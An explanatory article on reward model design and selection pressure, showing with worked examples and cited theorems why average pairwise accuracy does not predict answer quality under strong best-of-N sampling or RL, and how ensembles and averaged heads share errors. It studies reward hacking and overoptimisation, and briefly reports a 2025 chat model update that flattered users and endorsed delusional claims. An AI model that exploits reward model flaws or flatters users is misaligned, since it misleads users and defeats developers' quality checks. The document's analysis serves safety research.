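# How reward model design affects average accuracy and reliability under strong selection

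## Reward models, scoring heads and selection pressure

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers of chat assistants rely on these scores because human raters are too slow and expensive to judge all the answers needed to train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and train the language model to write answers that score well. They can also leave the language model unchanged, sample many answers to a prompt, and keep the one with the highest score.

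Either way, the score is a proxy for true quality as a careful human judge would see it. Engineers can build a reward model in several ways, and they usually compare the results by average accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs, drawn from the whole range of quality, that the model ranks correctly. It is less clear whether average accuracy also indicates how far to trust the highest scores.

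### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a rater preferred; the rater may be a person or another AI model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the usual training method from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

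P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The formula turns that gap of 1 into a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. The training loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice, so the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. The push on the score gap equals the predicted probability of the option the rater rejected, which is 0.27 when A wins and 0.73 when B wins. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore has almost no further effect.

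Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference between scores matters. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The labels are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%, and its own reward models reached 60 to 75% accuracy on validation pairs. Designs in this literature commonly differ by two or three percentage points, measured against labels that annotators often disagree about.

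### Backbone and head

Nearly all reward models of this kind start from a pretrained language model. Engineers replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a small scoring layer called the head. The rest of the pretrained model, called the backbone, turns the prompt and answer into a vector of features, usually a few thousand numbers computed at the answer's final token. In the standard version described by Lambert, the head is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to give the score.

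A reward model's backbone may have billions of weights, while a linear head may have only a few thousand. Training usually adjusts both, but the head can use only the features the backbone computes. If a correct proof and a plausible but incorrect one produce the same feature vector, any head on that backbone gives them the same score.

Some developers use other evaluators, such as a language model prompted to write a verdict. The designs below all output a score through a scoring head.

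### The designs

The plainest reward model has one backbone, one head and one score. It serves as the baseline for the rest.

Multi-head averaging puts several heads on a shared backbone and averages their scores. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, built a five-head version on Meta's open Llama 2 7B model. They updated only two randomly chosen heads at each training step to limit overfitting. The backbone runs only once per answer, so the design takes hardly more compute than a single head.

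An ensemble consists of several separately trained reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on the same data with different random seeds, so the members differed only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement (the variance of the scores times a constant λ). A hypothetical case with three members and λ = 0.5 shows how these rules can give different results.

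| | Member scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0, 1.2, 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.19 |
| Answer B | 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.80 |

The mean picks answer A because of one outlying score, while the other two rules pick B. The minimum protects against an inflated score as long as at least one member does not share the mistake, but it is conservative, which can also reduce quality somewhat. If all three members gave answer A 3.8, every rule would select it. Such a shared error is more likely when the members have much in common. The review of earlier work in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles whose members come from separate pretraining runs are more robust than ensembles that vary only the fine-tuning seed.

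Comparing members also requires a common scale, which Bradley-Terry training does not provide. Each member's scores can shift up or down by a constant, so members that agree on every comparison could still appear to disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, addresses this by adding a loss term that keeps scores centred near zero.

Weight averaging also starts with several fine-tuned reward models, but averages their weights instead of their scores. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than one of the original models. Ramé and colleagues introduced the method for reward models in 2024 and called it WARM.

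A larger backbone changes the features themselves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the relation between optimisation and true quality changes smoothly with the number of parameters in the reward model. But a larger backbone needs more pretraining, whereas an ensemble needs only repeated fine-tuning of an existing model.

An uncertainty head estimates how far the score may be from the truth. *RewardUQ* puts the common methods into one form, with a score r, an uncertainty u and an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β sets the width. The uncertainty can be the standard deviation across several small heads, or it can come from a Bayesian linear head, where u grows when an answer's features point in directions that the training pairs seldom covered. Other reward models predict a variance directly, which captures the scatter in raters'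 judgments rather than a shortage of relevant data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a full probability distribution. Most of these methods lower an answer's effective score when the uncertainty is high.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

A reward model affects answers only when someone uses it to select them. Selection pressure is how strongly that selection favors high-scoring answers, and most of it comes from two methods.

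Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a prompt, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. It does not change the language model's weights. Lambert writes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model. The model produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the language model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more probable. Over thousands of such steps the model can move a long way from where it began. To hold it back, developers subtract a penalty from the score:

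training reward = score − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, not the width of an uncertainty interval. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over answers from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. If a model had two possible answers, each with probability 0.5, and training moved them to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence would be 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed, and it grows fast when the new model often gives answers that the original almost never gave.

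The same measure applies to best-of-N, where the standard value is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive the formula, we rank all possible answers by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of N samples has density N × u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives the formula, which yields 0.64 nats for N = 4, 3.17 for N = 64 and 4.55 for N = 256. Each further doubling of N adds about 0.7 nats, so strong selection by this method soon takes a lot of computation. Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500 samples per prompt, or about 8.4 nats, and generating and scoring them for 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

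*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. With only two equally likely answers, one better than the other, the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the N samples. At N = 256, the paper's error bound guarantees that the formula is within 0.01 nats of the true value if no single answer has a probability above about one in 13 million. Long free-text answers can meet this condition, unlike one-word replies.

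Reinforcement learning typically moves the model much further from the original, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N does. Coste and colleagues plotted their PPO runs on a KL scale that reached 150, although they calculated KL differently for the two methods, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even at the same KL, the two methods can put different amounts of pressure on the reward model's mistakes, because best-of-N can only choose among answers that the original model already gives, while reinforcement learning can make rare kinds of answer common.

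### Overoptimisation

Suppose a user asks whether 91 is prime. One answer is "No, because 7 × 13 = 91." Another is four confident paragraphs long, with headings and a list of the divisors it has ruled out, and concludes that 91 is prime. A reward model may well score the second answer higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, explains that human raters tend to favour longer answers and that reward models learn to associate length with quality.

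If one answer in a hundred is inflated in this way, the chance that a sample contains at least one is about 4% for 4 answers, 47% for 64 and 92% for 256. When the sample size N is small, the reward model mostly sorts good answers from poor ones and the user benefits, but when N is large, an inflated answer is nearly always among the candidates and the reward model selects it. Overoptimisation is the point in selection or training after which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

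Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, the language model does improve at earning a high score, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the fault lies in what the score measures, so ordinary training metrics can miss it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that endorsed nearly anything users said, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. The company withdrew it three days later. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's own metrics.

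### Ordinary pairs and the top of the ranking

The inflated answer about 91 barely affects average accuracy. If one in a hundred answers is inflated like this, only about 2% of random pairs contain one. A new design could therefore gain several points of accuracy on the other 98% of pairs and still raise the scores of the inflated answers. Best-of-N with a large N would then return inflated answers more often.

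In principle, this allows a reward model to be better on ordinary pairs but worse among the answers it scores highest. Tail exploitability is how far true quality falls short in the small fraction of answers at the top of the ranking. For each design above, gains in average accuracy may carry over to that fraction, disappear there or turn into losses. Chen and colleagues reported losses for their five-head model, which was more accurate than the matching single-head model on test pairs but selected worse answers at the very top of the ranking.

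## Why average accuracy does not settle what happens at the top of the ranking

A result like the five-head model's can arise without anything odd happening inside the network. A short calculation shows how far average accuracy and quality at the top of the ranking can diverge, and a few theorems show which kinds of error cause this.

### True quality at each score rank

For one prompt, let u again be an answer's position, from 0 to 1, when all possible answers are ranked by score. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at position u. Q never falls as u rises if the reward model is perfect, and stays at μ, the average quality of a random answer, if the model is useless.

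The KL formula for best-of-N used the density of the winner's position, N × u^(N−1). It has this form because any of the N samples can win, and one at position u does so if the other N − 1 all land below it, which has probability u^(N−1). Averaging Q over this density gives the expected true quality of the returned answer:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The formula is based on the framework in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), which replaced scores with their ranks and studied selection on that scale. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) centred its analysis on the curve Q. The formula is exact if the samples are independent and no two scores tie. It also shows that the scale of the scores does not affect best-of-N, since stretching or squashing all the scores leaves their order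 unchanged.

In best-of-N sampling with N = 1, every position in the reward model's ranking is equally likely to be selected. With N = 64, the selected response comes from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%, and from the bottom 90% about once in 850 prompts. A reward model could therefore scramble the order within the bottom 90% and hardly change the results of best-of-64.

Gui and colleagues also worked out what one more sample is worth:

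V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

A new sample changes the result only if it beats the current winner. The weight u^N (1 − u) is the chance that the current winner ranks below position u and the new sample ranks above it. This weight peaks at u = N/(N+1), which is about the 98.5th percentile when N = 64, so whether a 65th sample helps depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling around there.

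### What pairwise accuracy fixes

Suppose answers are simply right or wrong, so that μ is the share of right ones. Two samples are both right with probability μ², and best-of-2 then succeeds whatever the scores are. One is right and the other wrong with probability 2μ(1 − μ), and best-of-2 then succeeds exactly when the reward model ranks that pair correctly. So

V(2) = μ² + 2μ(1 − μ) × accuracy

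Beyond N = 1, the only point on the curve that accuracy determines is N = 2. According to Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, accuracy above one half guarantees an improvement from one sample to two, while the extreme scores determine where the curve ends up.

A scorer's ROC curve plots the share of right answers above each score threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, and pairwise accuracy is the area under that curve. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that the accuracy of best-of-N on a given problem depends on the shape of the whole curve. Strong selection corresponds to the corner where the threshold is so high that few right or wrong answers pass, and curves with equal areas can have very different shapes there.

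When quality comes in degrees, accuracy does not even determine V(2). Mixing up an excellent answer and a terrible one lowers accuracy as much as mixing up two nearly equal answers, but the first mistake is far worse for the user.

### Two models with the same average

Two invented reward models rank answers, half of which are right and half wrong. Q(u) is the fraction of answers at quantile u of the ranking that are right. For model A, Q(u) = 0.21 + 0.6u up to u = 0.98, and 0.3 above that. For model B, Q(u) = 0.3 + 0.4u throughout. Model A separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply over the bottom 98% of the ranking, but 70% of the answers in its top 2% are wrong.

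Both curves average 0.5, as they must (Model A's average is 0.49992 before rounding). Integrating gives V(2) = 0.590 for A and 0.567 for B. The formula above then gives an accuracy of 0.68 for A, since 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.59, and 0.63 for B, so A would rank well ahead of B on a benchmark.

| N | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.590 | 0.567 |
| 7 | 0.669 | 0.650 |
| 9 | 0.666 | 0.660 |
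| 10 | 0.663 | 0.664 |
| 16 | 0.635 | 0.676 |
| 64 | 0.434 | 0.694 |
| 256 | 0.303 | 0.698 |

Model A peaks at N = 7, holds the lead up to N = 9, and from N = 44 does worse than picking an answer at random. At N = 64, at least one sample falls in the top 2% with probability 1 − 0.98^64, or 72.6%, and the returned answer is then right 30% of the time. In the other 27.4% of cases it is right about 79% of the time, which gives 43% overall. The flaw lowers Model A's average accuracy only slightly because only 4% of random pairs contain an answer from the top 2%.

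In the example, Q and V(N) each change direction once. Gui and colleagues proved that V(N) never changes direction more often than Q does, so if Q rises and then falls, there is a single best N, and an engineer can stop at the first N where another sample fails to help. Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that V(N) changes direction at most once for any bounded true quality, but it fails when Q is 0 for the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to 0.99, 0 from 0.99 to 0.9999, and 1 above that. V(N) then rises from 0.49 at N = 1 to 0.90 at N = 10, falls to 0.06 at N = 500, and is back near 1 at N = 100,000. Guaranteeing a single best N therefore requires an assumption about the shape of Q.

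Tests at small N can miss a flaw at the top of the ranking. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ, their values of V(N) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For δ = 0.001, this bound is 0.2 percentage points at N = 2, 6 points at N = 64 and 63 points at N = 1,000. V(N) can therefore still be rising at the largest N tested and fall later, as Gui and colleagues show.

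Accuracy can still be a good predictor in practice. The identity allows a sharp reversal but doesn't make one likely, and on the real reward models that Gui and colleagues tested, low accuracy predicted the failures about as well as a direct measure of the top of the ranking did.

### Average error and the worst case

Average squared error, the mean of (score − true quality)² over the original model's answers, is a more demanding measure than accuracy. A low average squared error limits the damage that selecting high-scoring answers can do, but the limit loosens as selection gets stronger.

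Selection multiplies each answer's probability by a ratio. Let C be the average of that ratio over the selected answers. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error among the selected answers is at most √(C × average squared error before selection). For best-of-N, C is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. If errors are typically 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average size of the error among answers selected by best-of-64 could be as large as 0.57.

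Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that a better selection method cannot remove this dependence. Their C describes a comparison policy, a better way of answering that one would like to match. For any selection method and any achievable C of at least 16, some combination of true quality and reward model with the given average squared error makes the method fall short of a comparison policy by at least ¼√(C × average squared error). With C = 32 and errors of 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.14. They also proved that best-of-N degrades once N passes a threshold, though a well-chosen N can be optimal when the original model gives good answers often enough. These are worst-case results for bounded quality, so they show what can happen at a given average error, and Huang and colleagues note that squared error may be a needlessly pessimistic measure.

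Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A sufficiently low expected error guarantees a good policy, but a learned reward can have low error on its data and still produce a policy far from the best one. They attribute this mainly to the change in the distribution of behaviour during training.

The problem is older than language models. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities where no assignment could beat a random one. Using predictive models both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit gave apparent employment gains of around 60%. They also show that models which are stable, well calibrated and accurate on held-out data can still produce such false gains, because optimisation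 favours the cases where a model overestimates the benefit.

### How the errors behave at extreme scores

Bounds of this sort allow for a loss but don't specify when it occurs. Determining when it occurs requires knowing what a very high score implies about the answer that received it.

Suppose that score = true quality + error, that the error is independent of quality, and that quality is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. A score of s then requires an error of s − 1 from a right answer or s from a wrong one. By Bayes' rule,

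odds that the answer is right = prior odds × p(s − 1) / p(s)

where p is the probability density of the error. A right answer always needs less luck, but how much this counts at high scores depends on how fast p falls. The table gives the chance that an answer is right when half of all answers are. The last column drops independence and makes the errors wider on wrong answers (standard deviation 1.5) than on right ones (1).

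| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors | Gaussian, wider on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 69% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 12% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |

With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the ratio p(s − 1)/p(s) equals e^(s − 0.5), which grows without limit as s rises. A higher score is therefore less likely to come from a wrong answer, so Q climbs towards the best possible quality and V(N) never falls. The climb is slow because the highest of N Gaussian errors grows only like √(2 log N). Gui and colleagues show that when quality is continuous, the shortfall from the maximum eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N). Halving the shortfall then requires raising N to its fourth power, for instance from 10 samples to 10,000.

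The density of Laplace errors falls by the same factor for each unit of distance. The ratio is then a constant, here e, so scores of 2 and 10 are equally good evidence. Q levels off above the average but below the maximum, and extra samples soon waste computation.

With heavy-tailed errors, the probability of a large error falls even more slowly. The table uses a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail shrinks as a power of the distance from the center. At large s, an error of s is almost as likely as one of s − 1, so the ratio returns to 1 and the score stops giving information about quality. Q and V(N) both return to the average for a random answer. Extreme scores also appear at smaller N, because about one answer in 92 scores above 5 in this example, compared with one in 63,000 with Gaussian errors. Gui and colleagues calculated that when answers are either right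 or wrong and half are right, best-of-N performance peaks at N = 11 with this distribution and at N = 22 to 24 with five degrees of freedom.

Better accuracy delays the fall in quality but does not prevent it. In simulations with a heavier tail (2.5 degrees of freedom), raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak only from N = 12 to N = 32. Even rare heavy-tailed errors are enough to cause the fall. If one answer in a million has a heavy-tailed error and the rest have Gaussian errors, those rare answers eventually dominate the top of the ranking.

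All three results require bounded quality and errors that are independent of it. The last column shows what can happen when errors depend on quality, even though every error is Gaussian. The logarithm of a Gaussian density contains the term −s²/(2σ²), so at extreme scores s, a difference in the spread σ outweighs any difference in average score. Gui and colleagues prove that if one quality level has wider errors than all the others, V(N) then tends to that level as N grows. If that level is below average, best-of-N eventually does worse than random choice.

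They also simulated this case, with quality spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 and errors widest on the worst answers. At a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, quality peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 at N = 512, to below the random average of 0. At a correlation of 0.8, the reward model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, but quality still fell by 0.60 between N = 32 and N = 512.

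Tails also matter in other work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, where optimizing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that this gap is independent of the goal, and some of the intuitions reverse. In its strong case, a lighter tail on the gap makes the goal collapse sooner. It also describes a benign case in which the correlation between measure and goal vanishes at extreme values of the measure while the goal keeps improving, so a low correlation among top-scoring answers does not by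 itself prove harm.

The weakest assumption here is that errors are independent of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined two open reward models and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. If errors were light-tailed and independent, true quality should have kept rising under optimisation, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen it fall in experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. They also give an example of how little dependence is needed for selection to fail. In it, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except for answers within one standard deviation of average quality, where it is normal with variance 4. The error averages zero at every quality level and has a light tail, but the highest scores all go to middling answers, so selection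 does not improve quality in the limit.

### When wrong answers overtake right ones

For right-or-wrong tasks, Yano and colleagues turned the competition between spread and average into a formula. Suppose that right answers have Gaussian scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers have mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n Gaussian scores is roughly the mean plus σ√(2 log n). Right answers start ahead if μc is larger than μw, but if σw is larger than σc the best wrong score grows faster. Setting the two maxima equal gives the crossover:

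n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

Pairwise accuracy in the same model is Φ((μc − μw)/√(σc² + σw²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two expressions depend on the spreads quite differently, as we can see from an example with a mean gap (μc − μw) of 1.

| σc | σw | Accuracy | n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 72% | about 23 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 74% | about 270,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 73% | about 4 |

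Cutting the spread of scores for wrong answers from 1.4 to 1.2 adds two points of accuracy and moves the crossover beyond any practical number of samples. Cutting the spread for right answers from 1.0 to 0.8 adds one point but moves the crossover from 23 samples down to 4. Both changes reduce noise and would count as improvements on a benchmark. Whether a design such as multi-head averaging resembles the first change or the second depends on which errors the heads share.

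The formula is a leading-order approximation, and Yano and colleagues describe n* as the point where wrong answers catch up, which need not be the best N. For the first row of the table, if half of all answers are right, integrating the exact distributions puts the peak at N = 7 or 8, with 67% of selections right. Accuracy then declines gradually, to about 65% at N = 23, and falls below 50% somewhere between N = 200 and N = 300.

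The formula also leaves out the share of right answers, and its result is very sensitive to the spreads. If σw were 1.25 instead of 1.2, n* would be about 3,000 instead of 270,000. An engineer can learn which spread is wider from a few dozen scores, but the exact n* estimated from them would be unreliable. The calculation also assumes that the scores stay Gaussian far into the tail, where samples are scarcest. Still, Yano and colleagues found that real reward models' scores for wrong answers often have a wider spread than their scores for right answers.

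### Reinforcement learning under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning reweights the ranking in much the same way. If training reaches the optimum of score − β × KL, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analysed the case where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that an answer's score equals its rank. The average true quality after training is then

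∫ Q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)), with u again running from 0 to 1

Training gives answers exponentially more weight the higher the reward model ranks them. The KL divergence from the original model depends only on β, so a reward model that misranks its best answers produces the same KL divergence as a perfect one but improves the answers less. Setting β = 1/64 gives a KL divergence of 3.16 nats and puts 47% of the trained model's answers in the original model's top 1%, nearly the same as best-of-64. The results for models A and B are 0.44 and 0.69.

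Zhang and colleagues assume that true quality is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the score is a fixed function of true quality, so that equally good answers always get equal scores. They tried functions that reverse part of the ranking. Two of these make the weakness of average accuracy plain:

- A reward model that reverses only the best 10% of answers orders 99% of random pairs correctly. With perfect optimisation, true quality heads for 0.90.
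- A reward model that gets the best 10% right and reverses everything below orders just 19% of pairs correctly. True quality heads for 1, and best-of-64 already reaches 0.98.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy among the best answers is what matters for reinforcement learning, and that ranking roughly the top 40% correctly is enough for near-optimal results at any KL. But they assume that the reward is a fixed function of quality, which probably understates the danger. Reversing the order of the best tenth of answers can only promote other answers from that tenth, which are all good. Real reward models can also give a top score to a bad answer, as model A does, whereas a fixed function of quality could do so only by giving every equally bad answer the same high score.

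Using ranks as rewards also hides the risk that a few enormous scores can distort reinforcement learning. Best-of-N depends only on the order of scores, but reinforcement learning trades their size against the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scores of the original model's answers have a heavy tail, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the original model arbitrarily close to zero.

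Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and the policy shifts just enough probability that 1% of its answers score above 1,000. Its average score rises by more than 10 with a KL of 0.15 nats, less than a quarter of the KL for best-of-4. If instead 0.01% of its answers score above 100,000, the average again rises by more than 10 and the KL drops to about 0.002 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), the first shift would require a KL of nearly 10 nats, and using the higher threshold would not reduce it.

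If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the original cannot be much better, because nearly all its answers are unchanged. The huge score is then almost entirely error. This holds even if error and quality are not independent. If errors are light-tailed, however, a weaker penalty leads to ever higher true quality, provided that error and quality are independent and true quality has no upper limit.

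The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL would both grow during training. They also searched directly for text that would get extreme scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. A policy that returned the best text they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 in average score at a KL of 13 nats, which is a very small gain for that much KL. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot exclude a heavy tail elsewhere. Developers can remove this particular risk by compressing scores into a bounded range, but that does not change the order of the answers, and therefore does not change Q.

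## What averaging several heads or models removes and what it leaves

Averaging several heads or models narrows the spread of scores on both wrong and right answers. In Yano and colleagues' model, under strong selection, a narrower spread helps on wrong answers but hurts on right ones. How much each spread narrows depends on how much error the heads or models share.

### Shared and private error

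Suppose that member j of a group of J heads or models gives an answer the score

score = true quality + c + u_j

Here c is the shared error, which is the same for every member, and u_j is the member's private error. Let each member's total error have variance σ², let any two members' errors have correlation ρ, and let the private errors be independent of each other and of c. Then c has variance ρσ² and each u_j has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging leaves c in place and divides the private variance by J:

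variance of the mean's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

With independent members the variance would be σ²/J. The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would give the same variance as the actual group:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five heads on one backbone use the same features, so their errors might have a correlation of 0.9. They would then count as 5/4.6, or 1.09, independent models. Three separately trained models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5. Adding more heads or models soon helps little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. That limit is 1.11 for the heads and 2 for the separate models.

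These correlations are illustrative, but researchers have measured similar values for language models prompted to act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares judges with the majority label of 100 human annotators. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) uses preference pairs with trusted labels, and *SynthAVE* (2026) covers a panel that checks product data for online shops.

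| Panel | Judges | Average ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, several prompts per model family | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The three frontier judges in the last row were right on 92% of pairs, compared with 63% for the open judges, but their errors overlapped more. Hossain and colleagues also trained two judges that differed only in their random seed, which is the closest case here to an ordinary reward model ensemble. Those two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

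The effective number is a summary that gives the true ratio of variances only when all members' errors are equally large, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out.

### How much averaging helps under selection

A smaller error variance over all answers does not determine how much selection improves. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab related the two by assuming that, over the candidates for a prompt, the error in the mean score averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v. They allowed the error to depend on the answer's quality.

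Take any positive number λ. The exponential of λ times the largest of N errors is at most the sum of the N separate exponentials, and each of those averages at most e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ bounds the average largest error by (log N)/λ + λv/2. The best choice of λ then gives

average overstatement of the winner's quality ≤ √(2v log N)

On average, the winner also falls short of the best candidate in the sample by at most twice this amount. If the members score every answer to a prompt too high by the same constant, the overstatement grows by that constant, but the same answer still wins.

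The bound depends on v and log N only through their product, so dividing v by the effective number m lowers the bound as much as replacing N with N^(1/m). The table shows this for N = 256.

| Design | ρ | Effective number | Single model with the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads | 0.9 | 1.09 | 164 candidates |
| Unlimited heads | 0.9 | 1.11 | 147 candidates |
| Three separate models | 0.5 | 1.5 | 40 candidates |
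| Unlimited separate models | 0.5 | 2 | 16 candidates |
| Five independent models | 0 | 5 | 3 candidates |

Averaging five heads therefore protects against inflated scores about as well as cutting the number of candidates from 256 to 164. Averaging is still the better choice if the extra scoring takes little compute, because cutting candidates also throws away good answers.

The bound fails if errors have heavy tails. Suppose a private error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The mean error of J members then exceeds t mainly when a single member's error exceeds Jt, which happens with probability J/(Jt)³, or 1/(J²t³). Averaging five members makes large private errors 25 times rarer but doesn't change the shape of the tail, so quality still falls, but at a larger N. If the shared error is heavy-tailed, averaging doesn't make large shared errors any rarer.

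An average ρ also hides which answers the members misjudge together. Take the earlier Gaussian example with spreads of 1.0 on right answers and 1.2 on wrong ones, where accuracy was 74% and wrong answers caught up at about 270,000 samples. Averaging five such members could have either of these results:

- If the members share all their error on wrong answers but have a correlation of 0.55 on right ones, the spreads become 0.8 and 1.2. Accuracy rises to 76%, and wrong answers catch up at about 23 samples.
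- If they share all their error on right answers but have a correlation of 0.62 on wrong ones, both spreads become 1.0. Accuracy again rises to 76%, and wrong answers never catch up.

A benchmark of random pairs could not distinguish these two ensembles. Hossain and colleagues found a related problem with votes. When errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

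### The mean of linear heads is one linear head

If f is the backbone's feature vector for an answer, a linear head with weights w_j and constant b_j gives the score w_j · f + b_j. The mean over J heads is

(1/J) Σ (w_j · f + b_j) = w̄ · f + b̄

where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the heads' weights and constants. This is a single linear head. An engineer could average the weights once, delete the original heads and get exactly the same score for every answer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for instance, describes ten linear heads on a frozen Gemma 2B backbone, with 20,480 trainable weights in total. Their mean needs only 2,048. *Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data* (2011) drew on the same idea for linear models that vote, where the equivalence is exact only in special cases.

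At scoring time, then, an averaged multi-head model can't compute anything that a single-head model couldn't, so any difference in their rankings comes from training. Chen and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for their five-head model and its single-head counterpart. With linear heads, the five-head model's losses at the top of the ranking must therefore come from the weights and features that updating two heads at a time produced, or from chance differences between training runs.

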